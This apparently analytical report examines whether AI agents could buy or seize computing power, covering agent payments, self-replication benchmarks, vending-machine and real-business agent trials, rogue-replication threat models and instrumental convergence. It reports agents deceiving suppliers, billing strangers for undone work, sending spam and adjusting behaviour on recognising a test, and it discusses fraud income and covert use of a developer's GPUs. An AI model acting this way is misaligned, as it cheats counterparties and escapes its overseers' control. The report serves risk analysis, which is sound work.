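The chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so no single government controls all of it. In 1942 the United States had most of the steel, copper, aluminum and oil it needed at home or nearby. Rubber was the main exception, and chips today are more like rubber because the country depends on distant suppliers for them.

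### Money with a state's authority behind it

A very rich private buyer could imitate part of the wartime program by paying for factories, promising to buy their output and covering the losses if demand disappeared, as Nvidia partly does with its purchase commitments. Such a buyer could have paid Ford to build Willow Run, but it could not have banned civilian cars, frozen wages or told copper mills which customers to refuse.

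The government also spent far more than any company can. Government consumption and investment rose from 9 percent of the US economy when the war began to 44 percent in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. A similar increase today would be about $11 trillion a year, roughly 14 times what Moody's expected six large cloud companies to invest in 2026. The government could spend so much during the war because it could tax people, borrow from them and ration what they bought.

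## What can an AI agent with money obtain today?

An AI agent can rent a GPU in minutes without further help once somebody has given it a funded account. But it can't own a chip, sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, so larger purchases depend on a person or company that will act for it. Agents that tried to earn money in 2026 mostly lost money, so they could not have paid for GPU rental for long.

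### Who owns what an agent buys

The law treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Almost every US state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract without a human reviewing it. The contract binds the people or companies using the software. If an agent rents a GPU, its user owes the rent and can end the rental.

Agents can negotiate. In Project Deal, a marketplace Anthropic ran for its staff, agents offered, haggled over and sold goods without asking anyone to approve a sale, though the goods belonged to employees rather than to the agents.

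Cryptocurrency gives an agent more practical control, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. But an agent with $1 million in a wallet could not sue a seller who took the money and delivered nothing.

Some governments want to change this. Delaware has proposed a type of company that an AI agent would manage day to day (Fortune, 2026). At the agent's direction, the company could own property, take on debts and sue. A person or another company would still have to be its sole member and keep it adequately funded. Delaware plans to try the idea only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has outlined "non-human corporations", according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). But other US states are moving to deny AI systems legal personhood (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood*).

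*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, makes a case for letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. It uses game theory to argue that without these rights, humans and AI systems would each do best to disable the other first, and that the many small trades these rights allow would give both a reason to cooperate.

Legal personhood would remove fewer obstacles for an AI agent than one might expect. A Delaware company run by an agent could sign its own lease for 10,000 GPUs, but the seller would still want a credit history, a large prepayment and the name of the company's owner.

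### How agents pay

Visa and Mastercard let an agent use a person's existing card. With Visa, the cardholder sets a spending cap, the agent can buy only from approved merchants, and in the early rollout the cardholder approves each purchase, according to CoinGecko's comparison of these products. Google's system, AP2, produces a digitally signed record that proves to a merchant that a human approved a particular purchase, as the payments company Eco explains. AP2 does not move the money itself.

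Other systems handle payments between machines. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed x402, which lets an agent pay for each request it makes to an online service. Stripe has developed a rival system, according to Fortune (2026). Splunk's *The Agent Economy* counts roughly 75 million x402 payments in thirty days, worth $24 million in total, or an average of 32 cents each. Anthropic pays SpaceX about fifty times that total every month for computing power.

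Bigger payments raise unsolved problems. Visa notes that the rules for disputing a charge are designed for one clear order from one buyer. If agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong. These systems therefore mainly speed up small purchases, which were already easy, while a company selling a $240 million cluster wants a signed contract and a bank transfer.

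### Tests of obtaining computing power

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures skills that an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four stages: getting the model's weights (the file that contains the model), getting money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider.

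The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. Models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and stay there. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself without being asked.

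It described success in the real world as unlikely, because an agent would have to complete every stage without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it.

Those scores are more than a year old, and current models would almost certainly do better. But RepliBench provides little evidence about whether an agent could earn enough to keep renting its machines.

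### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could run a small business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock its vending machine and decided to close the business. When the charges continued, it sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees".

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. A model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

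GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Both made good profits, but the best model reached only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn.

The newest models haven't always done best. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognized the test, remembered the original paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders and missed wholesale discounts, so its score may understate how well it would run a real vending machine, though it would face failing suppliers and complaining customers there too.

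Some agents made money dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In a real market, suppliers would soon stop selling to such a buyer on credit.

Running several vending machines is harder than running one. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents that manage a network of machines and pay for a site visit whenever they restock one. Four of the five agents did worse than a program following fixed rules for managing stock.

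### Agents in real businesses

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in the first phase of *Project Vend* and lost money. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase with newer models largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Better tools and a rule that the agent double-check prices and delivery times helped a great deal.

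The shop still depended on people to deliver goods and stock shelves. They also approved purchases, because Anthropic had given the agent no way to pay by itself, and they stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onion futures and from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better than the agent. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but the profits in the second phase give his claim some support.

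An office shop has ready customers. Three tests in 2026 gave agents real money and left them to find most of their customers themselves.

| Test | Starting money | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, July | $350 | 24 hours | $250.50 left, no new revenue |
| Seven agents, September | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue |
| Fifteen businesses, November–December | $1,000 each | 77 hours | 12 sales, every business lost money |

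The July agent ran an existing phone app with 61 users and gained only five more, according to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the September agents sent 2,797 spam emails, and that one of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Most of the agents chose to sleep much of the time.

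The third test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Andon Labs gave each business a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

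Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but each lost $203 on average, while Gemini's each lost $256. Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, although it sold nothing. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so this is weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year. The agents also had an easier start than an agent acting alone would have, because people had already opened the accounts. They could build a website and buy advertising but could not attract enough customers.

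### Could an agent pay its own rent?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considered agents that no human controls and that earn money to rent or buy more computing power. It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

METR gave fraud as one possible source of income for AI agents. If the agents took 5 percent of the money that criminals make from email scams against businesses, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR didn't expect identity checks to keep them from getting chips. They might also buy gaming GPUs, which METR estimated provided about 10 percent of the computing power available for running models. It thought authorities would struggle to find machines scattered over many sites.

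At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $200 million would pay for about 8,300 H100s for a year. That is a lot for a criminal organization but less than 0.02 percent of the world's AI computing power.

An honest agent would need much less to survive. A server with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour, or $526 a day. GPT-6 Astra's profit on Vending-Bench 2 averages $41 per simulated day, so it would take about 13 such vending machines to pay for one server. A server can run many copies of a model at once, so this is possible. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' September test together used about $2,800 of computing power in three days, or $133 a day each, and earned nothing.

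Several things have changed since METR wrote its analysis. Models are far more capable, so agents that can do what METR imagined are closer. But a one-year H100 contract cost more in April 2026 than in late 2024. Gaming GPUs probably make up a much smaller share of the total now, because the stock of AI chips has grown about ninefold. The November 2026 export rule gives data centers abroad a new reason to find out who owns their customers.

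Competition has increased too. If an agent can earn $1,000 a day by writing software on a $526 server, anyone with access to a similar model can rent a server and offer the same service. Prices then fall until the income barely covers the server's rent. An independent agent would have no advantage over those competitors unless it was better at the work or willing to break the law.

METR's conclusion still seems plausible for a few servers, or even a few hundred. It is harder to defend for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, because few sellers offer that much capacity and they want to know who their customers are.

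### Four budgets

Suppose an agent wants as much computing power as possible. It acts through a new US company that has one human owner, lawful money and no credit history. Prices stay at December 2026 levels, and the agent earns nothing. The entries for different periods are alternative ways to spend the same money, and the entries for larger budgets are rough estimates.

| Budget | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year | Within five years | Main friction |
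|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One H100 | The same H100, for 15 days | Nothing more | Nothing more | Price |
| $1 million | A few servers | 500 H100s for a month | 42 H100s for a year | Up to 19 Blackwell GPUs of its own | Price |
| $1 billion | A few servers | Perhaps 5,000 GPUs in small clusters | 12,000 linked GB300s for a year | Its own 25-megawatt site | Lack of credit, then power |
| $100 billion | A few servers | Little more than with $1 billion | Perhaps 270,000 GPUs, mostly taken from other tenants | 2.5 gigawatts of its own | Quantity, then power and permits |

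On the first day, an agent with $100 billion can get no more than one with $1 million, because both can rent only what providers offer to new accounts.

With $1 million, the agent can rent GPUs at close to the market price. If it buys them instead, it also has to pay for space and power, so it would end up with somewhat fewer than 19.

With $1 billion and no credit history, the agent gets 25 megawatts for a year, enough for 12,000 GB300s, the same as the unknown company in the earlier comparison. If a GB300 counts as two and a half H100s, this is about 28 percent less computing power per dollar than the agent gets with $1 million, though the chips are newer and linked by a fast network.

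Building is a much better deal than renting for an agent that can wait. At the costs of the 100-megawatt example, a site with chips and gas engines comes to about $40 million per megawatt, so the $1 billion that rents 25 megawatts for one year could instead buy that capacity outright. Building takes about two years and needs an air permit and local approval. Fuel and maintenance then cost roughly $10 million a year, which the agent would have to cover by setting aside part of the money or renting out some of the machines.

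With $100 billion, the agent can't find enough compute to spend it on. The 20,000 GB300s and 50,000 H200s on offer for early 2027 would cost about $4.3 billion a year. To get more, it could try to outbid existing tenants. For example, SpaceX could eventually give Anthropic notice and rent the 200,000 or more GPUs in Colossus 1 to someone else. If SpaceX accepted an offer of $30 billion a year, twice what Anthropic pays, the agent would have at least 270,000 GPUs. This would not add to the world's computing power, and nearly two-thirds of the agent's money would still be unspent after a year.

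Over five years, $100 billion could pay for 2.5 gigawatts of new sites with 1.2 million GB300s. Those chips would equal about 6 percent of the world's present stock, measured in H100-equivalents. The chips alone would cost $62 billion, more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue in its October quarter. The agent would also need turbines or fuel cells for every site, and dozens of public bodies could refuse permission. Banks and governments would first want to know why an unknown company was spending $100 billion.

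### An agent inside an established company

An agent that works for an established company avoids most of these problems because the company can already sign contracts, and its bank and suppliers know it. In the earlier comparison, a company with Microsoft's credit secured about twenty times as many megawatt-years as the unknown company for the same $1 billion up front, though it still owed most of its bill.

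The agent may not need to buy anything. If the company has idle machines and has given the agent access to them, the agent can start a job immediately.

The company using the agent then sets its main limits. Managers can cap what it spends, require a person to approve each order or, as Anthropic did with its shopkeeper, give it no means of payment. Companies also have reason to keep checking its work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

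An agent with no authority to buy anything could still influence large sums. Six cloud companies were due to invest about $785 billion in 2026. If an agent's recommendations changed how they spent 0.1% of that, the agent would redirect $785 million, nearly as much as the unknown company's whole budget. The cloud companies would still own any chips they bought, so an agent that wanted to use them for its own purposes would have to persuade its employer or use them without anyone noticing.

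## Would these frictions constrain a superhuman agent or only delay it?

The agent with $100 billion ran out of things to buy, but it was no better at planning or persuasion than today's models. A far more capable agent would easily get past some of those obstacles. Others would delay it almost as long as they delay a person, because they don't come from a lack of intelligence.

### What could remove each friction

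Some frictions come from how slowly people work things out. Finding idle GPUs, choosing a site, designing the cooling and negotiating a lease can take a team months, and a fast enough thinker could do most of it in an afternoon. Others last until someone such as a zoning board, an export official or a lender agrees. The rest come from physical processes that take time. Wafers spend months in a factory, concrete has to harden, and ships take weeks to cross the Pacific.

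Most purchases involve all three.

| Purchase | Better thinking | Other people's consent | Physical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 linked GPUs to rent | Finding a seller, agreeing terms | Credit, identity checks | Little, if the machines exist |
| New AI chips | Better designs, fewer faulty chips | A place in Nvidia's and TSMC's queues | 8–10 months |
| A grid connection | Simulating the grid | Approval by the utility and grid operator | 2–3 years for a substation |
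| Gas engines on the site | Design, choice of supplier | Air permit, zoning | Delivery and installation |

A quoted lead time may not show how much of the wait is manufacturing and how much is queueing. Wood Mackenzie's average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks in 2025, up from around 50 weeks in 2021. Building a transformer doesn't take more than twice as long as it did then, so most of the wait is now a queue. The agent could skip much of the queue if an earlier customer agreed to give up its place.

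The boundaries can also move. An agent that is good at persuasion may get a permit sooner. Physical time is fixed only for a given way of doing the job, and a different design may avoid a slow step, as fuel cells avoid the wait for a turbine.

### How much faster could a project go?

Suppose a share *p* of a project's time can be sped up *k* times, and the rest can't be sped up at all. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of its original time, so it runs faster by a factor of

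1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). If half of a project is thinking, an infinitely fast thinker finishes it twice as fast.

The 100-megawatt data center with gas engines needs about two years. Suppose search, design and negotiation take 6 months, then permits take 4 and then construction takes 14.

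| What changes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 1 |
| Planning is ten times faster | 18.6 months | 1.29 |
| Planning is instant | 18 months | 1.33 |
| Planning and permits are instant | 14 months | 1.71 |
| Planning and permits are instant, and construction takes half as long | 7 months | 3.43 |

Planning instantly would save the agent six months, in which the site could earn about $630 million in rent at $3 per GPU-hour. Planning ten times faster would save all but 18 days of that. In either case, the agent would still wait the same year and a half as anyone else.

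The calculation underestimates the agent a little because it assumes the project stays the same. xAI got its first 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days, mainly by starting with an empty factory and rented turbines, and a better planner would find more shortcuts like these. It might also shorten construction itself by scheduling the builders better.

The formula also describes only one project. An agent that could manage a thousand sites at once would have a thousand data centers after the same 14 months, if suppliers could equip them. Suppliers could not do so today, because a thousand such sites need 100 gigawatts, equal to five years of GE Vernova's planned turbine output.

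### The case for mere delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have many ways to get what it needs, such as earning or stealing money, hiring or deceiving people, or inventing technology that nobody has thought of. They compare it to a much stronger chess player, whose opponent can't predict the moves but can be confident of losing.

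In the earlier example, an agent with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages completed all four only 13 percent of the time. If it has ten separate routes with those odds, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. That assumes the routes fail independently, which is doubtful because investigators who trace one suspicious payment to the agent may close most of the other routes the same day.

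*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages in which industrial growth could speed up. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, at first doubling about once a year. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living cells do. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set.

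A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That is ten years for robot factories that double yearly, or ten weeks for machines that double weekly. The ten-year figure is based on roughly known technology. Nobody knows how to build the weekly-doubling machines, so the ten-week figure is much weaker support for the idea that physical time will stop mattering.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the yearly figure some independent support. Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimates that if AI and robots replaced human labor and industry used its output to build more capacity, the whole system could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time, without any other new technology.

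People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder expects people to consume a smaller share once factories can make their own workers. He estimates that output would double every 20 months even if people consumed half of it.

The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. So even during an industrial explosion, an agent buying machines would face premiums and shortages like those of 2026, and probably worse.

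Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI systems design robots at superhuman speed, but the bottleneck is physical work, because people still have to buy equipment and convert car factories. The American and Chinese governments choose to remove much of the friction by creating special economic zones without the usual red tape, because each fears falling behind the other.

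### The case for a real constraint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces their emphasis on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, to a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

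They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. In his talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, which took decades because owners gained little until they had rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

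Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim for a superhuman agent is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They make this claim in a newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to explain why they doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost. Better software would not have fixed that, because the difficulty was getting institutions to change.

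The evidence on permits, credit and export controls fits this account well. Oracle's difficulties in New Mexico did not come from a lack of engineers, and export controls, rather than poor planning, stop a Chinese company from buying 200,000 GB300s.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also making a recommendation when they write that many of the limits "are (and should be) external". People have to choose to keep external limits. Such a limit can be real and still disappear if governments waive the rules, as they do in *AI 2027*.

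### How the two sides answer each other

Binder replies that slow diffusion "may delay an industrial explosion but not stop it". Nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a few extra years of adoption negligible by comparison. He also thinks the comparison with earlier machines is misleading, because factories had to reorganize around the electric motor, whereas an AI worker could learn the job as a new employee would.

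*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems logically right. Slow adoption of today's agents is only weak evidence about agents that need far less supervision.

Binder argues that if some places refuse, another will always say yes. If one US state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the whole United States bans them, China will get the industrial base. Data center developers have behaved much as he predicts, withdrawing from hostile counties and building elsewhere.

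Trying another seller after a refusal works only if refusals are reasonably independent. US export controls apply to Nvidia's chips around the world, and few other companies make comparable ones, so a buyer can't simply go elsewhere. A single refusal matters more when a resource has fewer suppliers. Advanced chips are probably the extreme case, at least until another company learns to make them.

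Binder also responds to the worry that robots won't be able to do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Amdahl's law gives the same number, since 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. But while replaced workers can move to the remaining task, months saved on design can't make concrete harden sooner. His argument therefore applies better to how much an economy could eventually produce than to how soon the first new factory could be built.

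Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly by saying that he has misplaced the disagreement. They think AI's ability to improve itself matters much less than he does, because the improved system would face the same institutions. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, saying it depends on choices people have not made yet. That is honest, but it makes their view hard to test against a claim such as "industry will double every year".

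Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a more basic difference, which is that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on constant feedback from real use. If they are right, an agent would have to run many construction projects before it could become superhuman at running them, and its ability would grow no faster than its access to real projects.

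In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. An agent that acquires computing power for its own purposes may be more like an attacker than an adopter. It needs only a few sellers who will take its money or a few machines it can break into, not a reorganization of every company.

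So slow diffusion is a better argument against a sudden transformation of the economy than against an agent acquiring a few thousand GPUs. If the agent needs gigawatts of power, the argument regains much of its force, because building that much capacity requires many organizations to cooperate, and they can change their minds during construction.

Much of the rest of the dispute is about deadlines. A five-year delay matters little to someone asking whether industry will ever grow a thousandfold, but it effectively stops an agent whose owner will replace it with a newer model next year.

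### An agent that already has the hardware

A superhuman agent would more likely start inside a large AI developer, running on some of the world's best computers, than start outside and have to buy access to them.

If the developer runs 100,000 H100s and the agent uses 1 percent of them for its own ends, the agent has 1,000 GPUs without having to find a seller. Renting that many would cost $24 million a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

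A superhuman agent could also get more out of the same machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. Finding a method twice as efficient would help the agent as much as doubling its hardware, without the wait for new chips. The shortage of hardware is the one large friction that better thinking alone might remove, but researchers usually need computing power to test new methods, so the agent would still have to get some first.

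The agent would then need the consent of the developer's staff, who can limit which machines it uses, look for unexplained jobs and switch it off. They may be a weaker barrier than a bank's credit committee if they trust the agent and let it manage the cluster, but they may also be a stronger one because they can inspect everything that runs on the machines.

Either way, an agent that wants to replace the people who maintain its servers needs more than computing power. It also needs robots and a supply of spare parts, which it can get only as fast as physical work allows. *AI 2027* accounts for this delay. In its darker ending, the AI systems turn on humanity only in 2030, after people have spent more than two years helping them build a robot economy.

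### When a delay is worth having

A delay gives people time to notice what an agent is doing. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering that a project serves the agent's own purposes. The chance that they still haven't discovered it after *T* months is 0.95^*T*, which is 81 percent after 4 months, 49 percent after 14 and 29 percent after 24.

On these made-up numbers, cutting the data center project from 24 months to 14 raises an agent's chance of finishing undetected from 29 to 49 percent. Friction can therefore make a plan much riskier without making it more expensive.

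The real chance of detection would vary. A very capable agent would be better at hiding, but a large building site is hard to hide. People can also see a project without understanding it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, everyone can see the robot factories, and most people are pleased with them. Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of chips through ordinary channels before investigators asked where the chips had gone.

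People also have to respond once they notice. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. They favor resilience, which means spreading defenses across society so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. But they blame slow, rigid government for how little of this has happened, so they can't be sure institutions would use the extra time well.

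Rivalry could also waste the time gained from these delays. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A government that believed this would be reluctant to stop a suspicious project for six months while a competitor carried on.

A long delay also keeps the agent dependent on people for repairs, electricity and new parts, which gives it a reason to cooperate. That makes an early attack less likely, but it also makes the agent's behavior during the delay weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed people.

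### What is left of instrumental convergence?

So far both sides have assumed that the agent wants more resources. Several philosophers question how much we can infer about that, and frictions strengthen some of their objections.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom conflates, that resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. Similarly, conversion friction makes a running GPU less worth pursuing but no less useful to have.

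Gallow disputes the claim that a superintelligence would find resources cheap to acquire, arguing that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that its costs are low without knowing its desires. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, a detour to acquire computing power just keeps you waiting. The argument is persuasive about delay, which matters for some goals and not others, but less persuasive about price. An agent with $1 million gets half as many GPU-hours when the rent doubles, whatever its goal.

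Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random and asks which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it tends to favor plans that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and offer more choices later, but finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. For any two complete plans, it is as likely to prefer one as the other.

A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* described an agent that acts over a million time steps and can gain technology or resources early on. The commenter expected most agents with random desires to do so. Gallow answered that early investment creates two competing biases, because it opens up more plans but also makes the results less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

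The commenter then objected that comparing two complete plans is the wrong test. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger ones. For most sets of desires, the best plan could begin with the improvement, even though any particular plan that does so may be no more attractive than one that doesn't. Gallow answered that early investment opens up more plans but also makes the results less predictable. These effects create opposing biases, and he did not know which would be stronger.

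The commenter seems right about this second example, but real markets are less reliable. An agent that orders chips may receive them late, lose them to an export rule or find that the town has refused its data center. These possibilities leave more to chance, so friction strengthens the bias against buying.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction as Gallow and adds a third claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He gives the example that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because although he could use the money, he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim requires AI agents to lack such scruples almost completely, and Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't establish that they would.

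Obstacles that discourage a law-abiding agent from acquiring resources might push an unscrupulous one toward fraud and theft, the methods people should fear most. Both look more attractive when buying honestly means a two-year wait and a credit check.

Tarsney's definitions of power help clarify how friction affects the thesis. He describes a position by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the set of lotteries is larger in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might enlarge the set in this way, though he warns that this "involves quite a bit of idealization".

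Perfect fungibility is part of that idealization. If chips and cash exchanged instantly at a fixed price, an agent with $1 billion of chips could do anything an agent with $1 billion in the bank could do, and more of either would always mean more power. But if the agent with cash spends it on a five-year take-or-pay contract for compute, it can train a large model next month but can no longer use the money to hire a construction firm or wait for better chips. The cash and the contract each provide options the other doesn't, so these definitions don't determine which gives the agent more power.

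Tarsney proves that no ranking of power could settle every such case without more information about the agent's goals. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to a half and leave each of the others at a sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should rule it out, because the other option leaves a one-in-six chance of disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance to a half, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it to only a third.

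Real agents differ in the same way. With the same $1 billion, an agent trying to prove theorems might rent GPUs at once, one trying to change a law might hire lobbyists, and one trying to keep a hospital running might buy a generator and leave the rest in the bank. All three would accept more resources if they were free, but we can't predict from that what any of them will buy first.

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Instrumental convergence is much more informative about such an agent, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may reveal little about an agent in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. Consent frictions, which consist of other people's ability to refuse, are a large part of what keeps the world that way, so the thesis would become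 a better guide to an agent's behavior as people lost that ability.
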